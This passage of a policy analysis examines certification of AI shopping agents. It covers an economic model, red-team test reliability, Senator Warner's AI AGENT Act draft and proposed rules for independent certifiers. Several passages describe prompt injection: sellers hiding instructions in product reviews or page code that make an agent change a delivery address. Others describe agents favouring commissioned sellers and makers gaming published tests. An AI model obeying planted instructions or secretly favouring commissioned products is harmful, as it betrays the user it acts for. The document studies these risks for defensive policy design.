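|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's investment | 1.75 / 1.87 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 1.01 | 1.01 / 1.11 |
| Maker's investment | 1.89 / 2.10 | 1.01 / 1.01 | 1.08 / 1.08 | 1.96 / 1.96 |
| Platform's investment | 2.35 / 2.34 | 1.16 / 1.26 | 1.18 / 1.28 | 1.30 / 1.40 |
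| Value created | 12.39 / 17.5 | 9.46 / 10.5 | 9.65 / 10.9 | 11.52 / 13.6 |
| Risk | 0.020 / 0.029 | 0.043 / 0.050 | 0.041 / 0.048 | 0.020 / 0.0305 |
| Welfare | 10.90 / 10.90 | 8.78 / 8.78 | 8.99 / 8.99 | 9.86 / 9.86 |

The welfare figures and the percentages of lost welfare based on them are right, but the rows above contain errors. Subtracting the published risk and investment costs from the published value created would give the ideal a welfare of only 6.49, lower than any of the three rules. In the published table, certification also appears to make the maker invest more than the ideal amount (1.96 against 1.89), but the maker invests slightly less than the recomputed ideal of 2.10.

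### Would the maker apply for a certificate?

The gain from Certified Delegation depends on the maker wanting the certificate. In the main example, it doesn't.

Access protection is worth one-sixth of what the user and the maker could produce without the platform's cooperation, which is about 0.51 to the maker at the published investments. The maker also gets about 0.91 as its share of the extra value from a better agent, for a total gain of 1.42. But its cost rises by 0.6 × (1.96² − 1.01²), or about 1.69, leaving it 0.27 worse off even if the certificate is free. The maker would therefore rather stay uncertified, and the platform would keep its veto.

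Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the best threshold requires more than the maker would choose to do. They suggest subsidies for safety work, lower access fees, reduced liability or compliance bonds, which are deposits a maker can lose if it breaks the rules. A bond alone would worsen the shortfall because it adds a cost, so it would have to come with some reward.

The equations also show who could pay for a subsidy. The table below gives each party's payoff after its investment costs, once all three have adjusted to the rule. The last column uses a slightly easier threshold of 0.035, which requires an investment of 1.64.

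| | Platform control | User control | Certified, threshold 0.0305 | Certified, threshold 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 3.03 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| Maker | 1.31 | 1.76 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Platform | 4.44 | 3.72 | 4.47 | 4.23 |
| Total | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 | 9.76 |

Compared with platform control, users' gain at the best threshold is larger than the total gain, while the maker loses 0.13. A higher subscription price could therefore replace a public subsidy. The easier threshold may be an even simpler remedy, since it would make certification worthwhile for the maker and still achieve about 90% of the total gain. However, the platform would lose 0.21, so it would have more reason to resist.

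Zhang and Xu's main example has only one maker, but they also consider makers that differ in how cheaply they can improve their agents. The more efficient ones apply and the others stay out. This is the reverse of the adverse selection at TRUSTe, because Zhang and Xu's standard costs bad makers more to meet. A certificate for agents will attract good makers only if its tests are hard to pass with an unsafe agent.

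### False passes and false refusals

So far the certifier has measured risk perfectly. Zhang and Xu add a random error to each measurement, so an unsafe agent can pass (a false pass) and a safe one can fail (a false refusal).

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the threshold is still 0.0305. An agent with a true risk of 0.040 should fail but passes about 3% of the time. One with a true risk of 0.025 should pass but fails about 14% of the time. An agent exactly at the threshold is equally likely to pass or fail.

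If a certifier required an agent to be safe enough to pass 95% of the time, the agent's true risk would have to be about 0.022, at the edge of the range in which certification beats the other rules. The maker would have to invest about 2.87 instead of 1.96, which more than doubles its cost. Better measurement could therefore be worth more than a stricter standard.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how easily false passes occur in real tests of AI models. One widely used test, AdvBench, consists of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing without a single failure. A model that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. The test is much better at detecting common failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of a clean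 result.

More skilful attacks can reduce false passes more efficiently than a longer list of requests. In Kaur's illustration, an expert team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test requests, when testing for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests. But if the team could also break 90% of safe models, its failure to break one would be no evidence of whether that model was safe. A certifier should therefore try its attacks on agents known to be safe as well as on unsafe ones.

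Strict tests also produce false refusals. If a single successful attack meant failure, an expert team that can break 10% of safe agents would wrongly reject that 10%. Long tests have the same problem. In a test of 30,000 orders, even an agent that fails on only one order in 100,000 would fail at least once about 26% of the time. The certifier could run more trials and allow a few failures, so that one failed order doesn't disqualify a good agent.

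Zhang and Xu propose that after a false pass, platforms and users should have monitoring, someone to hold liable and a way to suspend the agent. After a false refusal, they propose letting the maker appeal and seek another test. False passes are the more serious error for agents that move money.

### How far the results hold

Zhang and Xu invented the parameters to show how the model works, and they say that neither these figures nor the dollar amounts in their shopping example estimate any real market. They therefore repeated the analysis with 14 variants, such as higher risk, more expensive investment or a more costly certification process.

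| Prediction | Variants that support it |
|---|---|
| The maker invests less under platform control than under user control | 14 of 14 |
| Certified Delegation, with the best threshold, beats both other rules | 13 of 14 |
| Some conditions favour user control and others platform control | 11 of 14 |
| Higher initial risk calls for a stricter threshold | 11 of 14 |

The first result is no surprise, because the maker's extra bargaining power under user control follows directly from how Zhang and Xu set up the negotiation. The second is more interesting but assumes that someone picks the best threshold. The last is odd, since most people would expect a more dangerous agent to always need a stricter standard.

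Other researchers would struggle to check these results. Zhang and Xu describe each variant in words, such as "higher baseline risk", without giving the new value. Their paper still contains a drafting note to update the list of variants "to match the code before submission" if the two differ.

A deeper problem, which Zhang and Xu acknowledge, is that one number, a, stands for both the agent's skill and its safety. In their model, a maker that spends more to pass a safety test automatically gets an agent that also shops better, and nearly all the welfare gain comes from the better shopping. But keeping detailed logs or deleting old order histories may do nothing for an agent's ability to find coffee. If safety work and product improvements were separate, a stricter standard would add costs and reduce harm but might not make the agent more useful. In the main example, the reduction in harm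 alone would be far too small to justify the cost.

Separate tasks also let a maker concentrate on whatever the certifier measures. In an example from the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a maker could train its agent to resist the planted instructions in a published test and neglect how the agent handles customers' data. This can't happen in Zhang and Xu's model, because the certifier measures total risk. In one side exercise they assume that only 15% of the maker's investment goes to safety, but they use it to compare platform control with user control, not to test certification.

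The model also leaves out sellers' prices, so a better agent always creates more value to share. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a shop whose sellers change their prices in response to AI. Under some conditions, an agent that chooses the best product for each customer leads sellers to charge more. Human shoppers in that model sometimes give too little attention to differences in quality, which keeps prices down. The agent takes full account of quality, so sellers of better products can raise their prices. The agent still chooses better than the customer would, but part of the benefit goes to the sellers. Zhang and Xu's estimate of the gain to users could therefore be too high.

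Finally, the certifier in the model makes mistakes but has no interests of its own. It earns no fees, has no large client to please, and is never offered a bribe. In the main example, though, the maker has a strong motive to offer one. An honest certificate would leave the maker 0.27 worse off because of the investment it requires. A false certificate would be worth about 0.42 to the maker, because it would give the same protection from refusal at the old investment of 1.01. By Strausz's reasoning, the certifier would refuse a bribe only if it expected that accepting would lose it more than the bribe in future business. Subsidies for honest applicants would narrow the gap between the two certificates, but repeat checks would still be necessary, since a maker could take the subsidy and still buy a false certificate.

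## The AI AGENT Act draft: a federal registry with private certifiers

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a US law that resembles Certified Delegation. His AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to admit agents whose makers have registered with the FTC, and private certifiers could check those agents. But unlike in Zhang and Xu's model, a certificate alone would not stop a platform from refusing an agent.

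### From draft to bill

Warner published the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 to collect comments, then introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. The Senate's official record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so someone will probably have to reintroduce it.

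The bill seems to have changed little between June and July. The introduced bill is 25 pages long, like the draft. The July summary in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), by Senator Mark Warner's office, repeats the June summary, *AI AGENT Act*, almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of the introduced bill describes the same main provisions. Smaller changes, such as a different deadline, might not appear in these accounts.

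The idea is older than AI agents. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) traces it to a bill that Warner first introduced in 2019. Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the 2019 bill would have let users of large social networks take their data to competing services. Goodman traces the idea further back, to a 1968 decision that made the US telephone monopoly let customers attach their own equipment to its network.

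### Which platforms and agents the draft covers

The draft gives every user of a large platform the right to appoint an agent to manage her online interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent gets no more access than she has. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Shops, social networks, financial services and AI services can qualify, so a company that runs a popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents.

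Most platforms are smaller than this and could keep banning every agent. Whom to count is also unclear. An airline may have 50 million loyalty programme members but far fewer who fly in any one month, so United, for example, could dispute whether the law applied to it. The draft's examples of online services don't include airlines, although Warner's office names travel booking as an intended use.

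The draft is also unclear about payments. It covers personal finance and mentions "financial accounts" among the things an agent must manage properly, but its list of what a user may delegate doesn't include transfers. The FTC could set special terms for sensitive settings and would have to coordinate its rules with banking regulators. Warner has also urged the Treasury to develop rules for agents in finance, according to Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

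Agents would access a platform through an interface that the platform provides. Davis Wright Tremaine compares this interface to a separate "door" and notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill might therefore leave Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet unresolved. Amazon would have to offer Perplexity an interface, but it is unclear whether Amazon could still block Comet when it acts through a user's browser.

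Each agent would owe its user duties that no contract could waive, even if the user consented. These duties would also apply to a platform's own agent, such as Amazon's Alexa, if it acts for users on a large platform.

| Duty | A possible breach by the shopping agent |
|---|---|
| Safeguard the user's data | It stores her login details without encryption |
| Don't benefit at her expense | It picks a dearer coffee because the seller pays a commission |
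| Avoid reasonably foreseeable harm | It buys from a seller with hundreds of fraud complaints |
| Follow her directions and reasonable expectations | It accepts a subscription to get a lower price |
| Use her data only for the task | Its maker sells her order history to advertisers |
| Act with the care of a prudent person | It orders again after an error without checking whether the first order went through |
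| Keep real-time records of its actions | It can't show her what it ordered and when |
| Don't hand on her authority without specific permission | It gives another company's agent access to her account |

Some of these duties also protect people other than the user. The draft's definition of user data covers information linked to any specific person, so an agent's maker could not sell messages that friends have sent to the user. But the agent would not have to tell those friends that software is answering them. The draft also would not require the maker to have insurance, which Australia requires of firms that receive bank data.

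### Registration comes before evaluation

Under the draft, a start-up whose agent reorders coffee must register with the FTC before the agent may use a large shop's interface. The FTC registers the company, as Australia does, rather than each agent. It may allow self-attestation, in which the company declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or a certifier it has recognised must evaluate the registration within 180 days.

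The agent can apparently start work before anyone has evaluated it, because the draft makes access depend on registration. In *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Senator Mark Warner's office presents the registry as protection against malicious apps like "This Is Your Digital Life", a quiz that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Under self-attestation, the maker of such an app could lie on the form and get up to six months' access unless a platform noticed. The office also expects certifiers to "accelerate pre-vetting", which suggests it wants some checks done before agents get access. The FTC could probably arrange this in its rules, for example by limiting a new agent to reading pages until someone has evaluated it.

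The draft attaches no consequence to a bad evaluation or a missed deadline. The FTC can remove the start-up from the register only if it finds that the company or one of its agents has violated the duties. One clause allows deregistration if an agent "has violated" a duty, while another makes the company responsible for its agents' violations when they form "a pattern or practice". If a single violation were enough, almost any maker could lose its registration, since even a good agent makes occasional mistakes. Deregistration would also remove all the company's agents at once.

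A deregistered maker loses its right of access, but platforms may still choose to work with it. CyberScoop reports that the FTC cannot bar platforms from using makers that fail the standards. The FTC can fine a maker, but must count each affected user as a separate violation. If an agent with 100,000 users kept no records, its maker would have committed 100,000 violations.

### What a certificate is worth

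The start-up may also seek a certificate from a private certifier that the FTC has recognised. The certifier writes and publishes its own standard, which must at least match the duties in the draft. The certifier must also carry out "periodic assessments", but the draft sets no interval and does not require a new test when the maker changes the underlying model. The AIUC-1 standard already requires tests at least every three months.

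A certificate creates a "rebuttable presumption" that the agent complies with its duties, meaning the FTC assumes compliance until it has enough evidence to the contrary. This may help less than it appears to in an enforcement case, where the FTC would normally have to prove a violation anyway. It should help more when the FTC evaluates a registration, since the start-up might otherwise have to show that its agent complies.

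The presumption covers only the agent's duties, most of which concern the user. A platform's security standards are separate, so the platform could refuse a certified agent that fails them. The certificate might still help the start-up on appeal, because the FTC must consider it "in any related proceeding".

In Zhang and Xu's model, makers invest in safety because a certificate protects them from refusal. Under the draft, a self-attested registration gives nearly the same protection, so the start-up has less reason to pay for a demanding test. This would change if platforms' own security standards required a certificate, which the draft would probably allow as long as the requirement was reasonably necessary to address a threat.

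### When the shop says no

If the shop finds that the agent obeys instructions planted in product reviews, it can refuse the agent under its own privacy and security standards. The standards must follow industry best practice and go no further than is reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or user data. The shop has to file them with the FTC, which publishes them but does not have to approve them first.

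The shop must explain the refusal to the start-up and report it to the FTC, which publishes the report without confidential details. The start-up then has 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that figure in brackets, which in a bill usually means it is provisional.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Does the agent have access? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up registers | Before the agent uses the interface | Not before registration |
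| FTC or certifier evaluates | 180 days | Apparently yes |
| Shop refuses and gives reasons | None | No |
| Start-up fixes the problem | [14 days] | Not until it shows that the agent meets the standard |
| FTC decides an appeal | None | Not unless the FTC grants it |

It makes sense to keep out an agent that a product review can hijack. But an agent that the shop blocks by mistake also stays out during its appeal, which could take months or years because the FTC has no deadline. Apple, by contrast, must answer developers within fixed periods under its EU order. The draft also has no rule for repairs that arrive after the 14-day limit. A start-up might need longer than that to make a model resist a new attack, and the shop should then have to reassess the repaired agent.

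The test on appeal favours the platform. The FTC "may" grant access if it finds the refusal "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by the platform. US courts use a similar test to review government agencies' decisions, under which a decision can stand if it was reasonable, even if it was wrong. Courts can defer to an agency partly because it has expertise and no product to sell. Amazon has the expertise but also has its own shopping assistants. It would be better to make the platform prove that the refusal was necessary, as the EU does. The FTC should also have to consider the start-up's evidence, which is not part of the test.

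A platform may be able to avoid this procedure. Another clause lets it refuse an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", whose maker has not registered, or whose user has withdrawn consent. The duty to give reasons, the 14 days and the appeal apply only to refusals under the security standards. If the shop accused the agent of repeated fraud, the start-up would have to file a general complaint that the shop had broken the law. An accusation of fraud is at least as damaging as a failed security test, so it should carry the same right to reasons and an appeal.

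### Fees and the platform's own agent

Platforms must offer access on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". They may limit how many requests an agent sends and charge for use above the limit. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The fee must be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and the agent's maker can ask the FTC to review it.

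An agent that checked a price 2,000 times an hour would send 48,000 requests a day, which would cost between $4.80 and $24 at the prices Parekh reports for Google's interfaces. Such a fee would discourage pointless traffic, but an agent that looked up the price once before ordering would pay nothing.

A shop probably couldn't charge for lost advertising, because that is not a cost of providing access. This limit stops a platform from setting fees that no outside agent can afford. But a site could lose much of its advertising income to agents and receive nothing in return. The 50 million threshold protects small publishers from this loss, but a large service that depends on advertising would have to find another source of income.

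The draft would let makers charge users a fee but bar them from using a customer's data to target advertisements at her. Warner's office would allow advertisements that don't rely on tracking users, and commissions on sales if the agent still puts the user's interests first. That condition would be difficult to enforce, since a commission gives the maker a reason to favour certain sellers.

If a platform connects its own agent to its service, it would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. This could have a large effect on Gmail, where Google currently reserves sending messages for selected partners. If Gemini can send mail, Google would have to let other registered agents send it too, provided they met its security standards. Google's ban on using Workspace data to build a rival product would also be hard to justify as a nondiscriminatory term.

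A platform may not change its interface or terms in a way that unreasonably undermines agents' access, even if the change had another purpose. It must also warn agents' makers before making changes that affect them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes over whether two interfaces are technically equivalent. For example, an outside agent might have every function that Alexa has but receive each answer two seconds later, and the FTC would need engineers to find out why.

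### The independence clause

The draft would bar the FTC from recognising a certifier if any single agent maker or platform owns it, controls it or supplies most of its revenue.

| Certifier | Could the FTC recognise it? |
|---|---|
| A platform owns it | No |
| One agent maker supplies 60% of its revenue | No |
| Two agent makers supply 50% each | Yes, because neither supplies a majority |
| Three agent makers supply a third each | Yes |
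| Ten agent makers own it jointly and none controls it | Probably |
| A thousand agent makers supply all its revenue | Yes |

A certifier with three equal clients could lose a third of its income by failing one of them, which is the kind of pressure an independence rule should prevent. The clause also doesn't address the conflict of interest at TRUSTe and among Gujarat's auditors, whose clients chose and paid them. TRUSTe had so many members that it would easily have passed the revenue test.

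The clause also does not stop a certifier from advising the companies it tests or owning shares in them. The draft says the FTC "may" recognise certifiers but does not require it to, so the agency could probably fill some of these gaps by demanding stricter independence. A later FTC could drop those demands, which is a reason to put the most important ones in the law.

The draft provides no way to appeal a certifier's decision. Users, platforms and makers can complain to the FTC about a platform or an agent, but the complaints clause does not mention certifiers. A start-up that fails to get a certificate could try another certifier or rely on its registration alone. This makes a wrong decision less damaging, but it also lets a maker with an unsafe agent keep trying certifiers until it finds a lenient one. If the FTC leaves evaluations to certifiers, a bad evaluation could matter more, and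 the start-up would have no clear way to contest it.

A shop that believes a certifier was careless can complain about the agent, but the certificate then counts in the agent's favour. The draft also has no procedure for withdrawing recognition from a certifier.

The FTC could still sue a certifier for deceiving the public, as it did with TRUSTe. However, its ordinary powers mostly cover for-profit businesses, so a non-profit certifier might not be covered. The heading of one enforcement clause mentions non-profit organisations, but its text extends the FTC's powers only to communications carriers, apparently because of a drafting mistake.

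### The FTC's workload and independence

The draft gives the FTC many new tasks but no money for them. The agency would have to write the rules, evaluate registrations, recognise certifiers, hear appeals, review fees, handle complaints and regularly check whether platforms and agents comply. If 500 makers registered on the same day and each evaluation took one person four weeks, the FTC would need nearly 80 people working full-time on evaluations to finish within 180 days.

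The draft gives the FTC a year to issue its main rules, but the law would take effect even if the rules were late. Platforms would then have to admit registered agents even if the FTC had not finished setting up the register.

Private certifiers could take over most evaluations, and AIUC-1's auditors already finish well within 180 days. The FTC would still need enough staff to repeat some of the certifiers' tests, or it could miss lapses like those at TRUSTe.

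Goodman raises a different concern, that the FTC has become less independent. For decades the law allowed a president to remove the agency's commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire them. Goodman argues that some provisions of the draft, especially the registration requirement, may assume more independence than the FTC now has.

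The FTC would decide which companies can reach users on the largest platforms, so a president who wanted to help one agent maker could press it to deregister a competitor. Deregistration would require a finding that the competitor had broken its duties, which a court could review. It would be easier to delay the competitor's appeal against a platform. Because the draft sets no deadline for these appeals, the FTC could keep the competitor's agent off the platform without ever issuing a decision for a court to review.

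Private certifiers offer only partial protection against political pressure on the FTC, because the FTC chooses which ones to recognise. Fixed deadlines and published reasons for its decisions would help more. Even a politically influenced FTC may be better for agent makers than having no one to appeal to, which is their position on most US platforms today. But an agency that can favour one maker over another could do harm that an individual platform can't, because its decisions would apply to every large platform.

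### Agents that make mistakes

Goodman also doubts that anyone can yet verify what the draft demands. Even a well-meaning maker may be unable to control its agent fully, and small errors can build up over a long task. She adds that current models' explanations of their actions are unreliable, and that when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused a bad result.

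These are serious problems, but the draft requires less than Goodman suggests. It requires records of what an agent did, but not why. A log of the product, price and time is enough to show that the shopping agent spent $35 when its limit was $20.

An agent's reasons matter more for the duty not to benefit at the user's expense. Goodman notes that an honest misjudgement of what the user wants may look just like self-preferencing. Repeated tests can often separate the two, even if the tester doesn't understand the agent's reasoning. A tester could offer the agent 100 pairs of equally good coffees at the same price, with a secret commission on one coffee in each pair, chosen at random. An unbiased agent should choose the coffee with the commission about 50 times, and would choose it 65 times or more in only about 0.2% of such tests.

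Deciding who should pay for an agent's mistakes is harder. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill has no rule for dividing such a loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's maker. An interagency group would propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, but its task is to protect businesses and the government and does not mention users. Bank of America has made liability one of its main concerns about agents, so the draft leaves out one of the rules that banks most want.

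Prompt injection makes liability even harder to assign. Sellers will try to make their products attractive to agents, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects regulators to struggle to separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation. The draft puts duties on agents and platforms but none on a seller who plants an instruction in a product description. It also measures an agent's care against that of a prudent person, an awkward comparison because a prudent person would never see text hidden in a page's code.

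Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. It could, because every new interface may contain flaws. But an interface that accepts only limited, revocable tokens could be safer than an agent in the user's browser, especially since platforms may set security standards for the interface.

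### Small developers

A user who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a maker under the draft. A hobbyist whose script reorders her coffee would have to register with a federal agency before using the shop's interface. She would owe herself the same duties that a large company owes its customers, including keeping records. Google exempts personal projects from its app review, and the draft could easily do the same for registration. Even without that change, the FTC could keep the burden small by offering a short self-attestation form. The fines are a smaller threat to her than to a large company because a violation that affects only one user counts once.

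The cost of certificates could burden start-ups with paying customers more than larger companies. The draft makes certification voluntary, but large platforms could require it in their security standards. If a certificate cost $50,000 a year, a start-up with 1,000 customers would pay $50 per customer, while a company with a million customers would pay five cents.

Warner's office expects start-ups to compete with the largest technology companies "on equal terms". One federal registration could save a start-up from negotiating with every large platform separately. But if the FTC takes a year to decide an appeal, a start-up with one product may run out of money, while a company like Meta can wait. A short deadline for the FTC to decide appeals would probably help start-ups more than cheaper certificates would.

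## The three designs compared, and the rules an independent certifier needs

Zhang and Xu recommend independent certification under public oversight because they see a serious weakness in each alternative. A platform knows its own login rules, server limits and patterns of abuse, but it can use a safety standard to raise rivals' costs or protect its advertising. A government agency has legal authority and no product to favour, but its rules may not keep up with changes in agents, and its staff may not know an interface well enough to settle everyday questions. An independent body can test agents and gains nothing if the platform's rivals fail.

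This is a judgement about institutions, and Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't determine who should certify. They allow an exception for low-risk connections, where a platform may review agents itself if it knows much more than an outsider could and has little reason to exclude anyone.

An agent can be low-risk and still unwelcome. One that only compares coffee prices can do little damage, but a shop that sells sponsored listings has a strong reason to keep it out. The exception suits a parcel company that lets agents look up delivery dates, because the company loses nothing when they do. A simple way to apply the exception would be to require outside certification whenever the platform offers a competing agent or earns money from pages the agent would skip. Amazon would then need an outside certifier, and so would Google for Gmail.

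### One shopping agent under all three designs

Suppose a start-up wants its coffee-buying agent to work at ten large shops. Assume that the agency in the government design examines each agent and takes as long as the Australian authority takes to accredit a firm.

The start-up gets its first approval fastest by applying to a single shop. Google's review of apps that read Gmail took one small developer two to three weeks. At that pace, one employee applying to ten shops one after another would need 20 to 30 weeks to get all ten approvals. An independent certificate like AIUC-1 takes 4 to 10 weeks and could cover all ten shops. The public agency takes more than four months.

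A month after approval, the start-up switches its agent to a new AI model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding about one version should not carry over to the next without a new assessment. They also report that leading AI companies release a model about every two months. At that pace, a newer model would often come out before a four-month examination ended. Even at four weeks per version, a certifier would spend 24 weeks a year on this one agent. It is more realistic to run a fixed set of automated tests, which might take two days, and do a full examination only when the change is material. Australia avoids the delay by accrediting the firm, but then nobody outside the firm tests the new model.

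Later, a researcher discovers that a seller can make the agent change the delivery address by hiding a certain phrase in a product review. The shop where this happens may notice dozens of parcels going to one address and can block the agent within minutes. The other nine shops may not hear about it. A certifier or a public agency could suspend the agent everywhere, but someone has to tell them first. The best response is for the shop to block the agent and report the attack to the certifier, which then decides whether to suspend it at the other nine.

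The start-up repairs the flaw, but one shop still refuses the agent, claiming that the agent sends too many requests. The start-up's logs show otherwise. If the shop is also the certifier, the start-up can only ask it to reconsider or go to court. Amazon's case against Perplexity took nine months to reach an appeal ruling, and that ruling didn't oblige Amazon to serve Perplexity's agent. A public tribunal or an independent panel could compare the shop's logs with the start-up's.

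| | Platform | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each of the ten shops | One agency; a tribunal hears appeals | One certifier; a public panel hears appeals |
| First application | 2–3 weeks per shop | More than 4 months | 4–10 weeks |
| New model a month later | 2 days per shop* | About 4 months, or no test if the agency accredits only the firm | 2 days*, or 4–10 weeks if the change is material |
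| Urgent flaw | Minutes*, at one shop | 3 days*, at all ten | 1 day*, at all ten |
| Disputed refusal | No outside appeal; 9 months for a court ruling | 6 months* | 30 days* |
| Knowledge | Its own traffic and fraud patterns, but nothing about the agent's conduct elsewhere | The maker's documents, outside reports and whatever it can legally demand | Test results, code and logs; attack data only if platforms share them |
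| Interest | Protects its customers, but also its advertising and its own agent | Has no product, but may face political pressure | Has no product, but needs fees |

\* Assumption. The other durations come from the cases.

The independent design does best of the three on a first application to many shops, and it handles updates without ten separate tests. It is weaker in an emergency, so platforms should keep a short-term power to block agents. Its advantage in disputes depends entirely on the assumed 30-day deadline, without which an independent body could be as slow as a court.

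Zhang and Xu list most of the safeguards an independent certifier needs but don't draft the rules. The wordings below are suggestions, and some of their time limits and percentages may need to change with experience.

### The same test for the platform's own agent

> The certifier publishes its requirements and pass marks. Every agent that acts in users' accounts takes the same tests, including the platform's own.

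Without this rule, a platform could press for a standard that its own assistant never has to meet. Senator Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would make platforms offer rival agents an equivalent interface, but that doesn't guarantee that rival agents and the platform's own assistant face the same test. If both take the test, a platform that demands an unreasonably high pass mark risks having to suspend its own assistant.

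The certifier should still keep some test cases secret, and it has the extra cost of testing the platform's agent.

A standard can apply the same wording to every agent and still burden some more than others. Suppose it requires agents to store passwords in separate, encrypted hardware. The shop's own assistant passes automatically because it runs inside the shop and never handles a password, while an outside agent may need months of work to comply. Where possible, the standard should therefore state the required result, such as "No one can obtain the customer's login details from the agent." The outside maker could then use a revocable token, if the shop issues one. A shop that refuses to issue tokens shouldn't be able to complain that outside agents store passwords.

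### Reasons that someone can check

> A platform that refuses a certified agent records the requirement the agent broke, the evidence and what would restore access. It sends this record to the agent's maker and the certifier within 24 hours. An automated block that lasts longer than 24 hours counts as a refusal.

A platform that has to write down its reasons at the time can't easily invent better ones after a complaint. The last sentence covers cases like Walmart's, where routine bot checks stopped an agent the company had agreed to admit. Zhang and Xu would make platforms liable for failing to give logged reasons.

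The rule is manageable if it requires one record for each certified agent a shop refuses. A shop that refused 20 of 500 certified agents in a year would write 20 records. Requiring a record for every blocked request would be unworkable, since a large shop may block millions a day.

Fraud cases are harder because a full explanation would tell the thieves what to change. Suppose the shop's software detects that an agent's orders match the pattern of purchases from a group of stolen accounts. The shop could send the complete evidence to the certifier and give the maker only a summary, such as the dates, the number of accounts and the type of fraud. An honest maker can't contest evidence it hasn't seen, so someone independent has to examine it on the maker's behalf. This is less fair than full disclosure, and the shop should have to show why the secrecy is necessary.

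### An appeal that ends

> A maker may appeal a platform's refusal or a certifier's decision to a panel appointed by the public authority. The panel decides within 30 days. Until it decides, the agent keeps access for actions the user can reverse, unless the platform shows a risk of serious harm.

The deadline prevents a platform from winning by delay, as it could under the AI AGENT Act draft, and the separate panel prevents a certifier from judging its own mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues go further by dividing the work between an arbitration authority, which would settle disputes over what information a company must hand over, and a panel of other qualified evaluators, which would re-examine contested findings. This division makes sense because deciding whether a trade secret is relevant takes different skills from deciding whether an agent is safe.

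An appeals panel needs experts who are available at short notice. If the makers of 500 agents file 50 appeals a year and each appeal takes three panel members five days, the panel needs 750 days of work a year, or three to four full-time people. That is affordable, but the panel would struggle if one new attack led to 50 refusals in the same week.

The rule on whether an agent keeps its access during an appeal matters as much as the deadline. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and each action saves the user time worth $1. Blocking the agent costs users $10,000 a day. If the actions are $20 coffee orders, the ten daily errors cost at most $200, so the agent should keep working during the appeal. If they are $5,000 bank transfers, the errors could cost $50,000 a day, so it should stop until the appeal is decided.

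The panel will sometimes miss its deadline. The default should then be to let the agent search and fill baskets again, but leave payments to the user until the panel decides. If the maker won automatically instead, an overloaded panel could let a dangerous agent back in. If the platform won automatically, it would have a reason to delay the panel by sending it too many documents.

### Certificates that expire

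> A certificate names the agent's version, its underlying model and the tasks it covers. It expires after 12 months. It also lapses when the agent changes materially, unless the maker has sent the certifier new results from the fixed tests.

Automatic expiry would have exposed the yearly reviews that TRUSTe skipped, because the seals would have lapsed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar rule for companies that build the most advanced models. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and would be downgraded automatically if they changed.

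It is hard to decide which changes count as material. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus on this and points out that an AI system's behaviour can change gradually. A workable list for shopping agents might include a new model, a new power such as making payments, and a new destination for customers' data. The agent's maker may not know about every change, because the model's supplier could alter the model without changing its name. The maker should therefore run the fixed tests every month, even if it has changed nothing itself.

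Test results don't always give a clear answer either. Suppose the old version fails 3 of 3,000 test orders and the new one fails 9. If the two were equally good, the new version would still have at least 9 of the 12 failures about 7% of the time by chance. The certifier should run more test orders before it withdraws the certificate. If ten times as many produced 30 and 90 failures, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

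Recertification can also make agents less safe, because customers keep using a version with a known security flaw while the maker waits for approval to update it. Makers should therefore release security fixes immediately and send the certifier the test results within a week. Some makers would be tempted to label ordinary updates as security fixes, so the certifier should check a random sample of updates with that label.

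### Suspending first and hearing the maker afterwards

> A platform or certifier that has logged evidence of serious and immediate harm may suspend a certified agent without a hearing. The suspension covers only the affected tasks and ends after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer extends it.

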